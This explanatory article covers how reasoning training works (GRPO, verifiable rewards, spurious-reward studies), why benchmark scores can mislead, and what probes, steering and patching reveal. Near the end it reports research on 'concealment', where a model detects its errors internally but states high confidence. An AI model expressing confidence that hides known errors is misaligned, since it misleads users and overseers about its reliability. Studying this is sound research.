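# What Probing and Representation Studies Show About Reasoning Training That Benchmark Scores Do Not

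## How models are trained to reason and how their internal states are read

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Initial training on a large body of text produces a base model. Developers now commonly follow this with reasoning-oriented training, which is any further training meant to improve multi-step problem solving in fields such as mathematics and programming. They usually judge the result with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. The score is the share of problems the model gets right.

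Two models could each solve 70 of 100 maze problems in different ways. One may keep track of the walls and work out a path, while the other may have picked up a quirk of the program that drew the mazes, such as a tendency to put exits on the right. Testing both on new mazes without the quirk would help show the difference, but only if someone has already guessed what the quirk is. Repairing faulty questions or allowing several attempts per problem (pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct) still yields only a count of right answers.

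A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit reasoning, where the model writes out its intermediate steps, from implicit reasoning, where those steps stay in its hidden states and only the answer appears. A model that writes a trace still does a great deal of computation between tokens, and the written steps don't have to match the hidden ones. Researchers need indirect methods to study the hidden steps, and all of these methods start from numbers inside the network.

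### Layers, activations and representations

Most current language models are transformers, whose parts Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out in detail. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to what was already there:

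vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers those weights produce for a particular input, so they change with every prompt. A representation is the vector of activations at a given layer and token position. A 200-token prompt in a 28-layer model therefore has 5,600 representations, one per layer and token, and anyone who wants to read the model's internal state must choose among them. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token's vector at the final layer, from which the model picks its next token. Other choices are just as legitimate and can give different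 answers.

### The training signals

The oldest training signal is imitation. Developers collect problems with worked solutions and train the model to give each next token of the solution a higher probability. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes imitation and the reward-based methods alike as ways of raising or lowering the probability of some text. The methods differ in where the text comes from and in the number that scales the training update. For imitation that number is 1 for every token, whether the token is part of the key step or filler. Rejection sampling is slightly more selective. The model writes the solutions itself, and developers discard those with a wrong final answer and train the model to imitate the rest.

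Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a stronger model's reasoning text token by token. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train the smaller models it released with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It is unclear how much of the teacher's computation the student learns along with the wording. The student could, for example, pick up phrases of self-correction as a habit of style.

In the next method, the model writes its own answer instead of learning from a supplied solution. A program checks the answer, and the result is the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the usual set-up for learning from human preferences but replaced the learned reward model with a checking function. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model trained with reinforcement learning and no imitation stage, a rule compared the final mathematical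 answer with the known one, and a compiler ran submitted code against test cases. A second reward covered format, mainly whether the reasoning was between the required tags, and neither reward scored the content of the reasoning.

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step earns the full reward. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) call this a false positive in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their alternative to outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final result, is process supervision, which gives feedback on each intermediate step. They had people mark each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, and they supervised only up to the first mistake. The dataset holds 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They used it to train a reward model, a separate network that ranks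 finished solutions; the model writing the solutions did not learn from it. *DeepSeekMath* also uses step scores to train the solver itself. A learned model scores every step, and each token is credited with the scores of the steps that end at or after it.

### What GRPO computes

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, turns rewards into pushes by comparing answers to the same question. The original version took its rewards from a learned reward model, while RLVR takes them from a checking program. The model samples a group of answers, and each answer gets an advantage:

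advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less so. Take four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from the mean are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squared difference is 0.25, their average is 0.25, and the square root of that is 0.5. Dividing the differences by 0.5 gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. (This uses the definition that averages over all four answers. Code that divides by three, as some statistics libraries do by default, would give about ±0.87.)

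| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, every answer's score equals the mean, so the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (The formula gives 0/0 here, which is treated as zero.) Four wrong answers have the same effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the chance of such a unanimous group, all right or all wrong, as p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the probability that the model solves the question and G is the number of answers sampled. With four answers, the chance is 12.5% for a question the model solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves 90% of the time. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, therefore discards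 unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones.

The division by the standard deviation is the disputed part. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. The second row of the table shows this extra weight: the single wrong answer gets a push of −1.73. An evenly split group still produces a larger update than a lopsided one, but the division narrows the gap. Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the whole group's update is proportional to the standard deviation with the division, and to its square without it. If the contrast between right and wrong answers is otherwise the same, the update from a three-to-one group is therefore 87% as large as that from an even group under GRPO, and 75% as large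 without the division.

The complete method also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, and many versions penalise drift from a frozen reference copy of the model. It matters more for the study of internal states that a final-answer reward gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A mistaken step in a correct answer is reinforced as strongly as the sound steps around it, so the reward alone is little help in predicting what procedure the model will learn.

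### Feedback from programs, and two meanings of search

Algorithmic feedback means labels or rewards that a program computes, such as an answer checker's verdict, a chess engine's evaluation of a move, or the recorded steps of a classical algorithm like a shortest-path routine. This excludes the human labels of Lightman and colleagues and the scores of a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction for individual steps, between a process reward model, which predicts whether a step is right, and a program, which can check the step against a stated rule.

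*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. This is true only of the property the program tests, since code that compiles may still do the wrong thing. Algorithmic feedback can also provide labels for studying a network's internal states, which human feedback mostly cannot. For example, a shortest-path routine computes the distance to every point along the way, and those distances are exact labels for what a network might be storing if it had learned the same procedure.

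Search-augmented training can mean two things. In the first, a search algorithm looks for a solution by trying moves, noting dead ends and backing up, and the model trains on the steps or outputs of that process. In the second, the model calls a search engine. It writes a query, reads the documents returned and perhaps writes another query before it answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) concerns the second kind and trains with GRPO. To study the first kind, researchers would look inside the network for candidate moves and their values. To study the second, they would look for some sign that the model lacks a fact and needs to look it up.

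### Present, used, learned

A researcher who suspects that the earlier maze solver tracks its distance from the exit could make three separate claims. The first is that the distance is present, meaning it can be recovered from the representation. The second is that the model uses it, so changing the stored distance would change the next move. The third is that training put it there, meaning it was missing before and would be missing without that training.

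Whether information is present in a model, whether the model uses it, and whether reasoning training produced it are separate questions. Information can be present simply because it was in the input. A network that has just read a sentence will usually carry traces of its wording, whether or not it needs them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes the problem to the experimental design. The researcher trains a model, then separately trains a classifier to predict a property from its representations, and the model's original task plays no part in this second step. An accurate classifier therefore cannot establish whether the model relies on the property. The model can also use information that the base model already had before reasoning training, and training can produce a property that nothing downstream depends on.

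To show that a model's internal states contain some information, researchers have to read it out. Showing that the model uses the information requires intervening on those states, and showing what training changed requires comparing the model with a second one. Much confusion in this field comes from using evidence for one of these claims to support another.

### The instruments

A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a label from a frozen model's representations. It computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In this example the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the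 third is. The researcher then reports accuracy on examples held out of the training. High accuracy supports the claim that the representations contain the property in a form a weighted sum can pick up. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the property is absent, since it may be present in another form. Researchers keep the probe simple because a larger one may learn the task itself, a concern reported in *On the data requirements of probing* (2022). The paper also reports that even a simple probe needs controls, such as the same probe on a network with random weights.

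Unlike a probe, which finds only what someone thought to label, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* explains that networks pack more features into a vector than it has entries, so a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. An SAE addresses this problem with a small network trained on the activations of a frozen model. It turns one representation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and uses that list to rebuild the original as a weighted sum of learned directions. A common training loss adds the squared error of the rebuilt vector to a penalty on the total feature strength, which keeps the list sparse. The output supports a claim that a recurring direction is present and active on certain inputs, but a person must interpret what the direction means, usually by looking at the texts that activate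 it most.

Both methods rely on the idea that models store features as directions in the space of activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes the evidence for this idea as extensive, but the idea remains an assumption in any particular case.

Representational similarity analysis, one way to measure how similar two networks' representations are, runs the same inputs through both networks and computes how far apart each network places every pair of inputs. It then correlates the two sets of distances, so the networks' vectors need not have the same length. A low correlation means that the networks arrange the inputs differently. The method can therefore reveal a difference between two models with equal benchmark scores, but it doesn't show what the difference is or whether it affects the answers. The correlation also depends on how the representations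 are scaled. The result of *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), which compares vision networks with brain scans, depends on these scaling choices, and the same caution applies to language models.

In steering, the researcher intervenes by adding a vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs, then observes how its behaviour changes. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes the usual way to find the vector, which is to take the average activations over inputs that produce one behaviour and over inputs that produce a contrasting one, and subtract one average from the other. An SAE feature can also supply the vector. If the model starts to double-check its work when the vector is added, then changing the activations in that direction is enough to cause double-checking. This doesn't show that the model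 ordinarily relies on that direction, because a large enough change may produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses by itself.

Activation patching stays closer to the model's unaided behaviour because the replacement activations come from a real run. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the procedure using a clean run, where the model answers correctly, and a corrupted run, where a small change to the input leads it away from that answer. For example, the clean prompt could be "3 + 4 =" and the corrupted one "3 + 5 =". The researcher copies the activations at one layer and position from the clean run into the corrupted one and measures how far the model's preference moves from 8 back towards 7. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this direction denoising and says it identifies activations that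 are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, which copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, identifies those necessary to maintain it.

Patching is the most direct of these tests of whether a network uses information. However, a patch replaces everything in the vector, so it shows where something important is located, but other methods are needed to identify what it is. Patching can also put the network into states it would never reach on its own. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, warns of this especially when researchers replace activations with zeros.

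Model diffing is the only one of these methods designed to test claims about what training changed. It runs the same inputs through two related models, most often a base model and its reasoning-trained version, and lists what differs, whether in probe accuracy, SAE features or the effect of a patch. *Reasoning as State Transition*, for example, compares seven models from one family: two only pre-trained, two with ordinary instruction training and three with reasoning training by distillation or reinforcement learning. How much a difference proves depends on how the two models' training differed. DeepSeek-R1 was trained in four stages: imitation of a few thousand examples, reinforcement learning, further supervised training on filtered samples and more reinforcement learning. A comparison with its base model would therefore show the combined effect of all four. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had only reinforcement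 learning, so a difference between it and the same base model has far fewer possible causes.

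## What a higher benchmark score leaves unexplained

A model's score can rise substantially under training that carries no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO, varying only the rule for assigning rewards. They tested each version on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the model had scored 49.4% before this training.

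| Reward rule | What earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | The most common answer, on questions where it is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer placed in the required box | +13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain that rewarding correct answers did. Rewarding wrong answers produced a larger gain than the coin toss, perhaps because many of the wrong labels were close to the right ones, so largely sound reasoning still earned the reward. That can't explain the gain from the coin toss, which rewarded answers regardless of their content.

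The effect was smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem American competition exam, random rewards added 10.2 points and ground-truth rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards other than ground truth changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. The effect also mostly did not appear in other model families. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, made large gains only from ground-truth rewards, and the scores of Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or fell with spurious rewards.

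### Where the random gains could come from

One explanation is that the training strengthened the model's existing tendency to write code. Before this training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it and wrote its own prediction of the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28% or 35% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Across the different rewards, 58.3% of the total gain came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

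Shao and colleagues tested this by making the model open every answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python. Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but the same sentence cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they rewarded answers only if they contained no Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect-label reward still helped on MATH-500, so the use of code explains only part of the improvement.

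The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those were right, against 61.5% of its answers in plain language. Almost all of its improvement came from problems where it stopped using code. Two sibling models therefore improved on the same benchmark through opposite changes in behaviour, which the scores alone would not show.

If most of the answers rewarded by coin toss were right, most of the penalised ones were right too, so this alone can't explain why the training favoured any habit. Shao and colleagues, in the paper's February 2026 revision, point to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Suppose the new probability may be at most 1.2 times the old one. A token that starts at 0.10 reaches the limit at 0.12, after which rewards stop raising it while penalties can still lower it. For a token that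 starts at 0.90, the limit would be 1.08, which is higher than any probability can be, so clipping never stops rewards from raising it. Over many random updates, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy and code use no longer rose together reliably, although individual runs still drifted up or down by chance.

Other researchers suspect that the test problems were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and reached the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's rate of exact completions fell to zero on LiveMathBench, a set released after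 the model.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, long expressions with random numbers and operations, and trained the model on them. Correct rewards gave steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The researchers conclude that contamination, meaning test material in the training data, explains the earlier results, rather than strong mathematical ability. The evidence of leakage is hard to dispute. The evidence that leakage explains the earlier results is weaker, because the new problems are a different type from those in MATH-500, as well as newer. A habit that helps with a geometry question may not help with a ten-step arithmetic calculation.

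Their paper also shows that part of the gain came from an artificially low starting score. The standard test wraps each question in a chat template, the fixed layout of a conversation. The base model had never trained on this template and did much better without it. Much of the improvement from reinforcement learning brought the model back up to the score it could already reach on the bare question. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post from the team behind the random-reward experiments, reports a similar result, in which an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

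Neither leaked tests nor writing Python easily explains every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never wrote code. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave an OLMo-2 model random rewards for its responses to strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string followed an instruction to solve a maths problem. The rewards were random in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the instruction led the model to do.

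In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that clipping makes a model's output more predictable under random rewards, but they find that predictability alone doesn't improve the model. They also argue that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, calls the question open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Several of these explanations are probably true at once. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives less controversial practical advice, which is to test on several model families and include a spurious reward as a control.

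### Looking for the memorised answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, went looking for the memory itself. They began with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 10 means it was as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among ten options. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of problem and answer. For Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

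The researchers then copied activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Copying feed-forward activations recovered more than copying attention activations. Recovery stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The researchers think layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and the later layers have adapted to pass it on. Scaling the activity of particular feed-forward neurons in this region raised or lowered performance on the contaminated problems.

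This is much closer to an explanation than a benchmark score, but whether "memorised" is the right word depends on how the authors chose their examples. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include any question it newly solved by switching to Python. They also chose MinervaMath as one of their two contaminated benchmarks because its score had moved so much, yet Wu and colleagues found that the same base model could complete only 0.37% of MinervaMath problems when given the first 60% of each problem. The scaling experiment links the neurons to the gain, but it is harder to tell whether they retrieve an answer or start a familiar method.

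### One attempt or many

Random rewards raise the suspicion that reinforcement learning brings out what a model could already do. Researchers have tried to test this for ordinary, correct rewards by giving the base model more attempts. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benchmark figure is the average over all problems. (In practice researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.)

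On a benchmark of two problems, a base model might solve each problem 20% of the time. After training, it might solve one of them 90% of the time and never solve the other.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The trained model is more than twice as good as the base model on a single attempt but clearly worse when each gets eight. Which model is "better at reasoning" depends on what the phrase means. The trained model suits a user who wants one reliable answer, while someone who can easily check answers might prefer the base model.

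In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing of the curves in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR-trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The base model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text solved more problems than its base model at every k they plotted.

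They conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often but gives it no fundamentally new ones. The pass@k curves support the claim about coverage well, and raising the trained model's sampling temperature to restore variety did not close the gap with the base model. The evidence is weaker that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model. It comes partly from a perplexity test in which the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. That test used 16 responses from each model to just two problems.

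A model given many attempts could reach a correct answer by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning traces for the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 (leaving out one ambiguous case) and 4 of 6. Guessing does not explain the result on GSM8K, but six problems are too few to rule it out on AIME. Programming offers some independent support, because a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess.

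The reply *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) applies the stricter standard generally, counting an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Its theory explains why rewarding only correct answers might also improve reasoning. Suppose 40% of a model's traces are sound, and that sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.54. Sound traces score 0.36 above it on average and unsound traces 0.24 below, so GRPO favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. This effect weakens as the two success rates get closer. The paper suggests that such an unfavourable starting point is why reinforcement learning alone worked poorly when DeepSeek tried it on a 32-billion-parameter base model.

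Direct measurements of reasoning traces give mixed results. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer depends on its trace and how well the trace supports the answer. Both can fall during RLVR even though it rewards correct answers. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, however, dependence on the trace rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and support for the answer rose from 0.23 to 0.42, as accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56. The authors suggest that the reasoning improves when the task can't be learned without it.

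*ProRL* (2025) challenges the idea that the base model limits what training can achieve. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on less familiar kinds of task, and reports problems that the base model never solved in any sample and the trained model solved every time. This conflicts less with Yue and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because they explicitly left open whether more training could eventually carry a model past its base. On both sides of the dispute, "never" means only that no sampled attempt succeeded. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing all of 1,024 attempts, so the samples can't distinguish a missing ability from a very rare one.

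Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, focus on how rarely a model samples some correct solutions. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model samples. If a correct solution has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and training draws eight answers each time it visits the question, the solution turns up about once in 12,500 visits. Meanwhile, common correct answers keep gaining probability, and rarer correct ones can lose it. Through this kind of training, a model can gain some correct answers that the base model rarely produces and lose others, but a benchmark score shows only the net change. The dependence on sampling may also explain why long training on suitable tasks gives different results from a short run, since each improvement changes which answers the model is likely to sample next.

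### Faulty tests and changing harnesses

The score itself can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, scores models by running tests on their repairs to faults in real software. OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

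OpenAI had picked those 138 problems because models often failed them, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still means that roughly 82 problems, about 16% of the full set, were faulty. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, and these effects are hard to separate near the top of the scale. If a model passes a test that rejects most correct solutions, it may be unusually capable, or it may have memorized the one solution the test accepts. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

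A score can also change when neither the model nor the problems do. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The software that connects the model to the test, called a harness, can control things such as how much of the earlier interaction the model sees. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores for the same model: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models. Each score measures the model and harness together, so the 37-point difference is not evidence of any change inside the network.

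### Asking the same question differently

A more careful test can reveal some of what a single score hides. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, generated puzzles about people standing in a line and posed each puzzle in two equivalent ways. For example, "Amy is in front of Bob" might become "Bob is behind Amy", with the statements reordered. With 1,024 people in the line, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original versions right, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs with usable answers. Changing "front" and "behind" to "left" and "right" cut its accuracy across all line lengths from 93.1% to 70.9%.

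Averages can hide this instability. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original wording and 72% on the alternative, but rewording turned 278 right answers wrong and 314 wrong answers right. More recent models do better. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort was almost perfect up to 1,024 people, though in a separate test with 2,048 it scored 94% on one wording and 65% on the other. Even a perfectly consistent model could be using a shortcut, because the questions were only about the two people at the ends of the line. A model can answer from a single statement involving one of them, without working through the chain.

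Test designers can also ask for more than the final answer. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) uses scheduling problems that have only one best solution, and the model must both count and list the activities it chooses. If the best choice is activities 3, 4 and 5, a model could correctly answer "three" while listing the wrong activities.

Splitting problems by type helps in another way. *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains over 3,000 new problems that each require one particular algorithm. The model DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale scored 92% on problems that need no optimisation, such as plain recursion, and 49% on those that need a globally best solution, such as dynamic programming. *AlgBench* attributes the gap to reinforcement learning that rewards solved problems without teaching the ideas behind them. The results fit that explanation but would fit many others too, because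 the benchmark compares finished models and doesn't vary how they were trained.

Even the label "reasoning benchmark" is a poor guide to what happens inside a model. In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) trained probes on the activations of five models to tell "knowledge" subjects from "reasoning" subjects. The probes worked fairly well, but their small advantage over a classifier that saw only the words of the prompts was not statistically significant.

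Better tests narrow the possibilities, but several questions remain that counting right answers, however carefully, cannot settle:

- Did the model work the answer out, remember it, or find a shortcut that the test's authors missed?
- Did training build a new procedure, or make an old one more frequent?
- When the model stops solving a problem, has it lost the method or just become unlikely to use it?
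- Does the written reasoning produce the answer, or does the model settle on the answer some other way?
- If two models have the same score, are they doing the same thing?

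## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's frozen activations. It may help answer questions that a benchmark score leaves open, such as which method a model is using or whether its activations predict a wrong answer. If the probe predicts one of these properties accurately, the network must hold some information about it. But a probe can use any difference between its groups of examples, and the groups usually differ in more ways than the one the researcher has in mind. For example, if all the easy problems in a collection are short and all the hard ones are long, a probe for difficulty could score perfectly by measuring length.

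### Reasoning type or prompt format

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model represents deduction, induction and abduction differently. Deduction draws a conclusion that must follow from its premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction picks the best explanation for some evidence. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model from Alibaba, 250 problems of each kind. The deductive problems were logic passages from LogiQA 2.0, the inductive ones were science questions from ARC-Challenge, and the abductive ones came from αNLI, where the model chooses which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe on the activations at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything.

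At layer 32, the probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class. A test with 5,000 random shufflings of the labels indicated that this accuracy was not due to chance. The activations formed three distinct clusters when plotted in two dimensions.

However, each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, so "deductive" and "from LogiQA" were two labels for the same 250 problems. The datasets differ in subject, vocabulary and layout, and αNLI problems have two answer options while the others have four. A second probe, trained to identify the dataset, necessarily also reached 100%, because its labels divided the problems in exactly the same way. The number of options was not the only clue, because a probe still separated the other two datasets almost perfectly when the researchers dropped αNLI and every remaining problem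 had four options.

For their main evidence, they used a regression to predict each activation from the name of the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

This conclusion is stronger than the test allows. Suppose that along some direction the activations average 5 on deductive problems, 3 on inductive ones and 1 on abductive ones. A regression on the dataset's name subtracts 5, 3 and 1, which makes the averages equal, so the probe would have failed whether the original difference came from layout or from reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and they leave to future work a version that removes only the number of options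 and the response length. Their study does show that the 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate kinds of reasoning, because the experiment could not distinguish them from separate datasets. The same objection applies to any probe whose classes come from different benchmarks.

The researchers also compared each of the model's written solutions with short descriptions of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning and assigned it to the closest. The assigned kind matched the intended one 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, although the model answered 86% of the problems correctly. They infer that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. The nine-point gap is small, but with several hundred solutions it is larger than chance would normally produce. The method is also crude, because it measures how similar two texts' activations are and could miss real differences in reasoning.

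Their causal test used steering. They took problems the model had got wrong and added a vector pointing from the average activation for one kind of reasoning towards the average for another. The model then solved 40.0% of the problems, which might look like a success. But random vectors of the same size recovered 31.7% on average, and five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the chosen one:

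p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

Random vectors are a useful control because almost any disturbance seems to give the model another chance to solve a problem it failed. But the test covered at most 15 problems, and with 20 random vectors the smallest p-value it could have produced was 1/21, or about 0.048. It could have detected only a very large effect, so it is weak evidence that there was no effect.

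### Predicting whether an answer is right

Researchers can avoid the problem of separate datasets by probing for correctness, because right and wrong answers can come from the same benchmark. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer in a reasoning trace was correct. Models trained to reason often keep checking an answer after reaching it, so the researchers stopped the model when the probe's score indicated that the answer was probably right. This cut the number of tokens by 24% without lowering accuracy. Because a program outside the model does the stopping, the probe only has to predict well, whether or not the model itself uses the information.

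Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether a similar signal could improve the reasoning. They trained probes on 100 problems from MATH-500 to predict whether a finished trace ended in a wrong answer. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong trace gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five sampled answers and 0.674 for the model's stated confidence.

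A probe could also predict the outcome from the end of the first reasoning step, with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier based on the words in that step. When asked to rate its confidence out of five, the model averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Yuan and colleagues describe this as concealment, in which the model detects its errors internally but expresses confidence in the text.

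A classifier that weighs individual words cannot check whether a calculation is correct, so its failure doesn't show that the error is invisible in the text. The network computes its activations from the prompt and the text so far, so a skilled enough reader could in principle recover anything the activations contain. The activations also carry information about the question, while the word-based classifier was given only the first step of the solution. Hard questions tend to end in wrong answers, so the first-step probe may have measured the question's difficulty rather than detected an error.

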